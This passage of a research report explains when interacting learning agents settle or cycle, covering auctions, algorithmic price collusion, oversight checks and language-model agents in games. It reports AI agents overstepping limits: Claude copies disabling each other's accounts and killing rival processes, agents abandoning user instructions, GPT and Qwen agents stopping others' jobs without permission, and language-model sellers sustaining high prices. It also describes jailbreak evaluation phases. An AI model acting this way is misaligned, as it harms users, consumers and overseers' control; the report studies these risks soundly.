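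The sample of agents can also hide a cycle. If a population contains only Rock and Paper, Paper simply looks better. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems outclassed may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

Noise can make match results look cyclic when the underlying game is not. If three agents are equally good and luck decides each match, the results form a loop a quarter of the time. Forty equally good checkpoints form 9,880 groups of three, so about 2,470 loops would appear by chance. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that adding random noise to a purely transitive game enlarged its Nash clusters. A developer should therefore compare the number of loops with the number that luck alone would produce, and check whether the same loops appear when the agents play again.

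## Do markets of bidding and pricing agents settle?

Learning agents settle in several standard auctions, but not in an auction where losers also pay and everyone knows what the item is worth to each bidder. Pricing agents may settle near the competitive price, settle far above it or cycle. The outcome depends on the payoffs, the learning rule and what each agent observes.

### Auctions and contests

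*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* applied its measure of the relative size of a game's potential part to five games in which agents bid for one item. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidder i's payoff is

uᵢ = xᵢ(vᵢ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the bid, vᵢ is the item's value to the bidder, and xᵢ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and an equal share in a tie. In an all-pay auction, losers pay their bids too:

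uᵢ = xᵢvᵢ − aᵢ

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid and losers pay nothing. In a war of attrition, the winner also pays the highest rival bid, but losers pay their own bids. In a Tullock contest, everyone pays their own bid, and each bidder's chance of winning is proportional to that bid.

The paper plots potentialness but doesn't list the values. It describes potentialness as very low for the all-pay auction and much higher for the first-price auction, second-price auction and Tullock contest. The values below follow from the payoff formulas for two bidders who both value the item at 1 and choose bids from a very fine grid between 0 and 1. The last column gives the paper's experimental results.

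| Game | Potentialness | Did learning converge? |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 0.00 | No |
| First-price auction | 0.37 | Yes |
| War of attrition | 0.39 | Yes |
| Second-price auction | 0.50 | Yes |
| Tullock contest | 0.79 | Yes |

The all-pay auction has almost no potential part because the benefit and cost of a higher bid cancel on average. If the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, raising a bid by 0.1 costs 0.1 and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is also worth 0.1. The rest of the game is a contest to bid slightly more than the rival. The bidders outbid each other until their bids are close to 1, when one of them does better by bidding zero. The other can then win with a tiny bid, and the process starts again.

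The first-price auction has a strict equilibrium. If bids must be multiples of 0.05 and both bidders choose 0.95, each earns 0.025 on average, and a bidder who switched to any other bid would earn nothing. Learning converges here even though random games with potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, so the strict equilibrium again predicts convergence better than potentialness does.

First- and second-price auctions have the same harmonic part. To see why, subtract a bidder's first-price payoff from their second-price payoff:

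xᵢ(aᵢ − highest rival bid) = highest bid overall − highest rival bid

Both sides are zero if the bidder loses or ties. The highest bid overall is the same number for every bidder, so it acts as a potential. The highest rival bid doesn't depend on the bidder's own action, so it is nonstrategic. Changing the payment rule therefore leaves the harmonic part unchanged. The same argument links the all-pay auction to the war of attrition.

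The paper says the shared harmonic part supports the intuition that the rule for choosing the winner determines how hard an auction is to learn. But the payment rule can matter too. The all-pay auction also gives the item to the highest bidder, yet in the two-bidder example, the squared size of its harmonic part is more than three times that of the first-price auction.

### Why private values change the all-pay result

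Learning does converge in some all-pay auctions where bidders know only their own value for the item. A strategy in these auctions is a rule that assigns a bid to each possible value. The same study tested two bidders with four possible bids and up to four possible values, and considered only rules that never lower the bid as the value rises. Potentialness increased with the number of possible values. With two or four values, the auction had a pure equilibrium, and the learning algorithm converged to it.

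Private values help bidding agents settle because they make a rival's bids unpredictable without requiring the rival to randomise. Suppose two bidders each have a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and both pay their bids, win or lose. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids v²/2. A bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.32, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 on average. Bidding 0.18 or 0.5 would earn 0.30. Each value therefore has one best bid. When both values are known to be 1, every bid in the mixed equilibrium earns zero on average, so a bidder has no incentive to keep to the equilibrium probabilities.

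### How price cycles work

Sellers can get into a similar loop, called an Edgeworth cycle. They undercut each other in small steps until margins are so thin that one of them jumps back to a high price. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that such cycles can be an equilibrium when sellers take turns setting prices and care about future profits.

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, used their model. Two sellers have no costs, buyers purchase 1 − p units at price p, and the cheaper seller gets all the sales. If prices are multiples of 1/6, one cycle runs as follows:

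| Turn | Move | Rival's price | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A raises its price to 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B cuts to 3/6 | 4/6 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A cuts to 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.22 |
| 4 | B cuts to 1/6 | 2/6 | 0.14 |
| 5 | A cuts to 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

B then raises its price to 4/6 and the roles reverse. Each seller earns 0.061 per turn on average, about half of the 0.125 it would earn if both always charged 1/2. The cycle is still more profitable than staying at cost, where both would earn nothing.

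When profits are close to zero, a seller loses little by raising its price, but each seller prefers the other to go first, because the first to raise its price gets undercut. In Maskin and Tirole's equilibrium, sellers therefore randomise between waiting and raising the price. The result is a few large increases and many small cuts. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) warns that a monopolist's prices can show similar patterns for other reasons, such as differences in how much customers search, so the pattern alone does not prove that sellers are undercutting each other.

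This cycle depends on sellers reacting to past prices, so the payoff table for a single round would not predict it. If sellers set prices simultaneously in one round, undercutting leads to the bottom of the price range and stops there. The potential–harmonic split could capture the cycle only if each complete pricing rule counted as one action.

### Q-learning sellers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied two Q-learning sellers that set prices simultaneously. The sellers' products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller did not win every customer. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round, so it had to learn what to charge in 225 situations. Each seller therefore had 15²²⁵, or about 10²⁶⁴, possible pricing rules, which is too many to calculate the split directly.

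The sellers never communicated, but their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level (the equilibrium of a single round) to the monopoly level. Of 1,000 sessions, 64% settled on constant prices, 24% alternated between two combinations of prices, and 12% followed longer cycles.

Klein found that when Q-learning sellers took turns instead, they often settled on a fixed high price if few prices were available. With more prices, they increasingly followed Edgeworth cycles whose average price was still above the competitive level. Siegieda (2026) repeated the set-up and found stable monopoly prices, other stable high prices and incomplete Edgeworth cycles. Some cycles had average prices similar to those of the stable outcomes, so the average price alone may not show whether a market settled.

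These sellers settle partly because they stop experimenting. Both studies reduced random exploration towards zero, after which the pricing rules barely changed. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) calls it an open question whether Q-learning sellers that keep exploring would cycle, but its analysis of traffic games suggests they would.

Most other learning rules bring prices down when the cheapest seller takes the whole market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven learning algorithms for 10 million rounds. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive region, meaning the lowest few prices allowed. Pairs settled within 10,000 rounds when both algorithms could work out what every alternative price would have earned, but took a median of 600,000 rounds when they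 learned only from their own profits.

Low regret alone does not guarantee competitive prices, because the coarse correlated equilibria of this game include outcomes with high prices. The stronger condition of no swap regret rules out those outcomes. A seller's swap regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one price with another every time it used the first. If neither seller has swap regret, each earns at most the margin of a single price step.

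### Collusion or an artefact of learning?

High prices can arise without collusion, for example because sellers never learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" to mean high prices that sellers maintain by punishing price cuts. To test for punishment, they forced one trained seller to cut its price for one round. The rival then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

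Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced this pattern in 1,024 pairs of sellers. They then stopped all learning and tested whether the pricing rules really worked as punishment:

- Forcing a seller to raise its price made the rival cut its own price in 94% of pairs, much as it did after a price cut.
- In 89% of pairs, play reached the same prices or the same cycle from every starting point, so it would have returned after any disturbance.
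- When sellers faced a program that would keep its price high until undercut and then punish them forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds.
- When sellers from different training runs met, their average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The most important test was whether a seller could profit by changing its prices. A one-round cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But the best possible plan against the partner's fixed pricing rule, which could involve several price changes, raised a seller's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the sellers had stopped exploring and so never found these plans.

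Calvano and colleagues have evidence for the opposite view. In their experiments, sellers that gave little weight to future profits charged much lower prices, as expected if the threat of retaliation kept prices high. After a small forced cut, both prices also fell further before recovering, which the researchers considered hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point. Play did return from every starting point in 92% of sessions, but they interpreted this as an ability to restart cooperation. In a 2023 reply to critics, they again classified the behaviour as genuine collusion and distinguished it from high prices caused by optimistic initial estimates.

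The two sides agree that retaliation makes a one-round price cut unprofitable, but disagree about whether that is enough to make a cartel stable. A seller that could work out its rival's rule would have a reason to abandon the high price, so "incomplete deterrence", as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, fits the evidence better than a stable cartel. In a small additional test that supports their view, they retrained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%.

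High prices can also arise without punishment. The learning rule UCB favours prices that have earned well or been tried only a few times. Klein describes simulations in which two UCB sellers, with little noise in demand, began trying the same prices at the same time, so neither learned how much it could gain by undercutting the other. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, two UCB sellers also stayed close to the maximum price.

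*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that if one firm uses any no-regret algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue, prices approach the monopoly level, although neither firm's program contains a threat. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) therefore warns that tests for punishment can miss some high-price outcomes. It adds that high prices from algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful. Customers pay the same high prices with or without threats, but when there are no threats, banning them would not lower prices, while disrupting the pairing of the two sellers might.

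Other critics doubt that the Q-learning results matter in practice. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

### Language-model sellers

Language models avoid the long training period because they can start setting prices from written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that these models sustained high prices in a market with differentiated products. Bichler and colleagues found that when the cheapest seller takes the whole market, whether prices stay high depends on how a firm sets up its agent.

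The study compared two main designs. A full-history agent sees the raw record of past prices, including its rival's, and posts a new price every round. A summary agent sees only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it chooses a probability distribution from which the system draws its prices.

Two full-history agents kept prices high and left consumers only 15% of the total gains from trade, while two summary agents moved to the competitive region and left consumers 95%. The full-history result comes from five runs of 300 rounds, and the summary result comes from ten runs of 2,000 rounds per version.

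Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggest that the difference came from the information agents received. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents that saw the full history stayed near 1, even when they had to output probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved this value, and the complete 50-round summary design reduced it to 0.13.

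The agents' written notes suggest a reason. Full-history agents sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to cut prices later in response. Summary agents mostly wrote about which prices had recently sold well. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the summary agents' behaviour with a simple rule that favours recently profitable prices, changes slowly and tends to avoid prices above its current range. Notes may not reveal how a model reaches its decision, but the pricing experiments support the same explanation.

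Among markets with different mixtures of agents, some settled and others cycled. The table gives results from single runs of 300 rounds with Gemini 3 Flash. In these runs, the maximum price was 0.36 and the summary agents updated every round.

| Sellers | Behaviour | Average market price, last 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One full-history and one summary agent, rival prices visible | Settles near the maximum | 0.356 |
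| The same pair, rival price hidden from the summary agent | Cycles | 0.26 |
| Three full-history agents | Cycles | 0.26 |
| Four full-history agents | Settles at the maximum | 0.36 |
| One full-history and two summary agents | Ends at or near the competitive region | 0.11–0.12 |

In the second market, the full-history agent repeatedly raised its price, and the summary agent followed while staying slightly cheaper. The full-history agent then briefly undercut it to win back customers before raising its price again. This pattern resembles an Edgeworth cycle. The summary agent earned 71% of the profits in the last 100 rounds, even though its rival had more information. Each market was run only once, so the difference between the markets with three and four full-history agents does not show that adding a seller stabilises prices.

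High prices also depend on the opponent. One algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned kept its price just below that of a full-history language model and took 71% of the profits. After about 200 rounds, the language model gave up its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, so their results may not carry over to markets where firms use different systems.

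These agents adapt in different ways while they sell:

| Agent | What changes during the market |
|---|---|
| UCB and other standard learners | Stored estimates or network weights |
| Q-learning sellers | The table of estimated values; the pricing rule barely changes once exploration ends |
| Frozen Q-learning sellers | Nothing; they only react to the previous round's prices |
| Language-model sellers | The market history and notes in the prompt; the model's weights stay fixed |

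A language-model seller can therefore change its behaviour substantially without any training. Convergence theorems for FTRL do not cover such a seller, because its instructions, memory and access to information together determine how it responds to results.

### Evidence from real markets

Automated pricing is common, but many deployed programs may follow simple rules rather than learn. A study of 1,600 best-selling Amazon products found that over a third had algorithmic sellers in 2015. Prices set by fixed rules can also fail to settle. Klein describes how one Amazon seller priced a biology textbook 25% above a competitor each day, while the competitor's program matched the price. The price eventually reached $23 million, a level that a $100 book would pass in 56 days at that rate.

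The strongest evidence about competition comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues used changes in pricing behaviour to infer when stations adopted algorithmic pricing between 2016 and 2019. After adoption, margins rose only in markets with more than one station. When both stations in a two-station market adopted it, margins rose by 28% on average. If the software had only predicted demand better, one would expect stations without competitors to benefit too. The increase was also gradual, which Klein considers consistent with algorithms learning to coordinate.

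The study had no direct data on the algorithms, so it does not show whether they learned, punished price cuts or followed fixed rules. In a separate study, Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay estimated that pricing algorithms raised prices at large online retailers by 10%. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cautions that existing data cannot isolate which features of algorithms or markets cause such increases. But Fisher (2025) cites evidence that landlords' pricing algorithms make rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn.

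Sellers and buyers are both beginning to use language models. Vendors already offer designs for merchant agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve, according to Bichler and colleagues. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the predictable biases of shopping agents, which harmed consumers without any agreement between the firms.

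## What can someone overseeing interacting AI systems predict and check?

An overseer with a reliable payoff table can often predict whether learning agents will settle and which outcomes will attract them. The table can't show whether those outcomes are acceptable, because the agents' payoffs may leave out other people's interests. The predictions are much less reliable for language-model agents, whose weights usually stay fixed after deployment.

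### Settling and safety

Whether a system settles, where it ends up and whether people should accept the result are separate questions. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a potentialness of 1, and learning agents reliably settle on mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. But if the players are two sellers and defecting means cutting prices, their customers may prefer mutual defection.

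Agents learning in a game with exactly one strict equilibrium may not settle there either. Bichler and colleagues prove this in their survey of agentic markets by adding a third action to Matching Pennies. The table uses one set of their payoffs and labels the third action Stop.

| | Player 2: Stop | Player 2: Heads | Player 2: Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stop** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |
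| **Player 1: Heads** | −1, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: Tails** | −1, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Stop–Stop is the only strict equilibrium, and each player gets 1 there. But if both players mostly use Heads and Tails and only one switches to Stop, that player gets about −2, which is worse than losing. Play that starts with mostly Heads and Tails keeps cycling, and each player averages about zero. The overseer therefore needs to know where training starts as well as which equilibria exist.

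*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats unstable dynamics as a risk in their own right. It argues that when agents keep adapting to each other, it is not enough to ask which equilibria are desirable. The risks it lists include feedback loops, chaos and phase transitions (abrupt changes in behaviour when some quantity crosses a threshold). A single agent can also get stuck in a loop, but several adaptive agents can become unstable in more ways.

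The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, adds that developers build and test today's systems in isolation even though they will soon interact. Isolated tests can miss capabilities that agents gain from one another. The foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack by OpenAI agents, which became more capable by using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

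### What cycling does to an evaluation

If agents cycle, a test result may apply only to the phase tested. In the earlier example, a defender can guard well against role-play or coded text but not both. Suppose each side gains 1 when it wins and loses 1 when it loses. Odd-numbered versions of the defender guard against role-play 95% of the time, and even-numbered versions do so 5% of the time.

| Defender | Guards against role-play | Best attack | Attacker's average gain |
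|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 95% | Coded text | 0.9 |
| Version 8 | 5% | Role-play | 0.9 |
| A past version picked at random for each prompt | 50% | Either | 0 |

The average over versions is exactly one half, the equilibrium value, but every version is easy to beat. A developer who tests version 7 with role-play attacks and then deploys version 8 would expect it to block 95% of them, but it blocks only 5%.

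Testing at regular intervals can hide the defender's weak phase. If the developer tests every second version, the defender scores 95% each time and looks stable. Testing versions at random avoids this. If the defender is weak half of the time, testing five random versions has a 3% chance of missing the weak phase. If it is weak 10% of the time, the developer needs to test 29 versions to have a 95% chance of catching it.

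Averages across groups can mislead in the same way. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each group of nine agents had to divide its requests between two resources, A and B. A group completed all eight of its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When each agent in a group saw a different random number, 158 of 216 choices were for A, against 160 in the comparison groups. The average hardly changed, but the choices were split differently within groups, which allowed nine of the 24 groups to complete every job.

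### Checks and their costs

The table lists six checks. N is the number of agents, m is the number of actions each agent has, and K is the number of saved checkpoints.

| Check | What it requires | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a payoff table | Fixed strategies and a clear score for each agent | Repeated runs of mᴺ combinations | Someone has to choose the list of actions |
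| Compute the harmonic share | The complete payoff table | Grows exponentially with N | Does not show where play goes |
| Find sink equilibria | The direction of every gain | One pass over the preference graph | Ignores the size of gains |
| Measure exploitability | A frozen agent and an opponent trained to beat it | One training run per checkpoint | A better opponent may exist |
| Replay old checkpoints | Saved agents | K(K − 1)/2 pairings | Misses strategies that never appeared in training |
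| Look for recurrence in logs | Regular records of every agent's strategy | Storage and comparisons between times | A long loop may not close during the run |

The number of matches needed to fill a payoff table grows quickly with the number of checkpoints. Forty checkpoints form 780 pairs. If each match scores +1 or −1, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 400 matches per pair, or 312,000 in total.

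Errors in the table affect some conclusions more than others. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, study exploitability in two-player zero-sum games, adding up what both players could gain by switching. If player 1 uses strategy p and player 2 uses q, this total is

(player 1's best payoff against q) − (player 1's payoff when player 2 best responds to p)

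If no entry in the payoff table is wrong by more than ε, each of the two terms in the exploitability total is wrong by at most ε, so the total is wrong by at most 2ε. But a tiny change in payoffs can move the calculated equilibrium a long way. An overseer should therefore measure how exploitable the agents are, not how far they are from an estimated equilibrium.

The bound depends on the largest error in the table. With 780 entries, each with a standard error of 0.05, the largest error is typically about 0.17, so the bound guarantees only that the estimated exploitability is within about 0.33 of the true value.

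**Harmonic share.** Measurement noise can make a game look harmonic when it isn't. Suppose agents are indifferent between all their actions, but their measured payoffs contain independent random errors of equal size. The measured payoffs then form a random game, so the harmonic share can be large, especially with many agents.

One remedy is to split the matches into two halves, compute the harmonic part from each, multiply the two results edge by edge, and add up the products. The sum estimates the harmonic part's squared size, and because the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel on average.

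The calculation also takes more time and memory as the number of agents or actions grows. The method in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* uses a matrix with on the order of N²m^(2N + 2) entries for N agents with m actions each. Building the matrix for four agents with seven actions each took about two to three minutes. The next table gives the matrix's exact size for different numbers of agents with five actions each, assuming eight bytes per entry.

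| Agents | Edges in the graph | Matrix entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 4 | 5,000 | 25 million | 200 megabytes |
| 6 | 187,500 | 35 billion | 281 gigabytes |
| 10 | 195 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 305 petabytes |

An analyst can avoid this matrix by solving the equations for the potential φ directly, since each equation involves only one combination of actions and its neighbours. But a game with ten agents and five actions each still has almost 98 million payoffs to measure.

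**Sink equilibria.** This check needs less precise data because only the direction of each gain matters. If a gain is too close to zero to determine its direction, the analyst can draw arrows both ways and see which sink equilibria remain separate. In the game with the Stop action, the graph's two sink equilibria are Stop–Stop and the loop of Heads and Tails. The loop indicates the cycle that a search for strict equilibria would miss.

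An analyst can look for cycles in the logs by comparing the agents' strategies at every pair of times. Later strategies stay close together in a run that settles, whereas in a cycle they move apart and then come close again. The comparison must include every agent, because one agent can return to an earlier strategy when the others have not returned to theirs. In Matching Pennies, for example, player 1 passes through 50% Heads twice per loop, once when player 2 favours Heads and once when player 2 favours Tails.

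Logs often record only actions, so the analyst must estimate probabilities from them. A window of 100 actions gives a standard error of about 0.05 but averages out any cycle shorter than the window. Recording how long play stays near each combination of actions also helps, because stays that keep getting longer suggest a stable cycle, not convergence. If play is chaotic, a long log may still show how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

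### Do the predictions apply to language models?

Like the language-model sellers described earlier, most deployed language-model agents adapt through their prompts, so the convergence theorems do not cover them. These agents can also invent actions missing from the payoff table. Experiments with simple games show that even a complete table may not be enough to predict what these models do.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of Matching Pennies in which player 1 wins a larger prize for matching on one action, Top. The models were Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With payoffs in units of the basic prize, the game is:

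| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The gains around the loop are 1, 1, 1 and k − 1. The harmonic share is 100% at k = 2 and 48% at k = 8, but agents cycle in both cases under the replicator dynamics. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because its probabilities must keep player 2 indifferent.

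The language models instead chose according to their own prizes. When they reasoned before answering as player 1, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8, close to the 96% found in an earlier experiment with people. At k = 2, the pooled choices split almost evenly, but only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies.

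The models often identified the equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of replies, and all 16 from Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium probabilities before arguing for a single action. Models also failed to follow the probabilities when Foster told them which ones to use. A tool that supplied random numbers reduced their average error on that task from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0.

The tool helped less in the game, because some models rarely used it when the prize was large. Gemma 4 requested a random number in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8. Even with the tool available, an opponent playing against four of the six models could earn an estimated 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Foster used half of the replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure its payoff, to avoid overstating this gain.

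Every decision took place in a new conversation, so these experiments test predictability rather than learning. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models from 2024 play 50 rounds with a record of past moves. The models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, played against themselves and in all 12 ordered pairings of different models.

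In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round of self-play when asked only for an action. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected. Pairing it with any of the larger models led to mutual defection, so results from self-play did not predict results in mixed pairs.

The names of the actions mattered more than the payoffs. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation rates fell from at or near 100% to between 36% and 52%. Renaming the actions leaves the potentialness at 1, so the split cannot explain the drop.

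Play can match an equilibrium on average and still be easy to exploit. In Matching Pennies, pairs of larger models alternated between Heads and Tails, playing each almost equally often, yet one side gained an advantage of up to 64 points over 50 rounds. For example, if both players choose Heads in odd rounds and Tails in even ones, each plays Heads half the time, but the player who wants to match wins every round.

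Familiar games may also make models look more capable than they are. On 48 random games with neutral labels, the best of the four models played close to an equilibrium in 42% and the worst in none. Nie and colleagues asked a Qwen3.5 model to find equilibria in unnamed zero-sum games. Even counting the best of four attempts, it came close in 34% of games with two actions per player and 2% of games with five. Training on smaller solved games raised its success rate on the five-action games to 61%, so training can correct some of the weakness.

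### When agents can change the game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with far more open-ended actions. In one, three copies of the same Claude model, initially unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

A simple payoff table would predict an endless loop, since each agent gains by replacing the others' version with its own. The agents did start overwriting each other's versions, but they also disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models either ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

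Given these endings, an overseer has to ask how a conflict settled. A run is stable if one agent has locked out the others, but that outcome is hardly acceptable. Even a truce may leave some users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, for example, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents abandoned their original instructions.

Similar agents can also fail by acting alike. Anthropic found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents competed for a limited job queue by sending automated requests up to 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Theorems that assume agents move one at a time offer little reassurance about such systems.

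*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured group outcomes in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic calendar, and group orders and bookings. It compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse in every setting.

With the shared computing budget, communicating teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. One problem was that many agents never acted. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. A team like this could look stable in a log because most of its members were doing nothing.

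*Worse Together* does not test the potential–harmonic split, because Paliskara and colleagues did not estimate a payoff table or train the agents during the experiment. Many failures came from inaction or poor communication, which can happen at any harmonic share. In the group-order setting, for example, a user's request reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of cases, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67%.

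The study also shows how much computation it would take to estimate payoffs for such agents. Running 74 of the scenarios once with communicating Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), an average of 46 million per scenario. A payoff table for four agents, each with three possible sets of instructions, would have 81 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would use about 74 billion tokens at that rate, although small teams would probably need fewer.

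### When to intervene

An overseer can change the agents' payoffs, how they learn or who interacts with whom. A developer that trains all the agents can change all three. A regulator overseeing competing firms may be able to change only the market rules and the information that agents receive.

Interventions work best when they address the cause of a failure. In the clinic scenarios, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. Many agents had booked urgent patients for a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. When instructed to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the teams succeeded for 95.3% of patients.

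Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes from the group-order setting. When they changed nothing, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, with 47.4% succeeding. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

GPT and Qwen agents that shared a computing budget often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so an overseer who tracked only the group's total score would favour behaviour that users might reasonably object to.

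The limit for priority games shows that designers cannot remove every harmonic part by adjusting payoffs. Trying to stop a cycle can also do harm. In Jordan's game, players earn more on the cycle than at the equilibrium. If inspectors choosing between two sites settled on one, people at the other would know they could safely break the rules.

Whether a cycle is acceptable may depend more on its worst phase than on its average. Suppose a service can either stay at a quality of 2 or alternate between 4 and 1. The cycle has the higher average, 2.5, but if users need a quality of at least 1.5, its quality is too low half the time.
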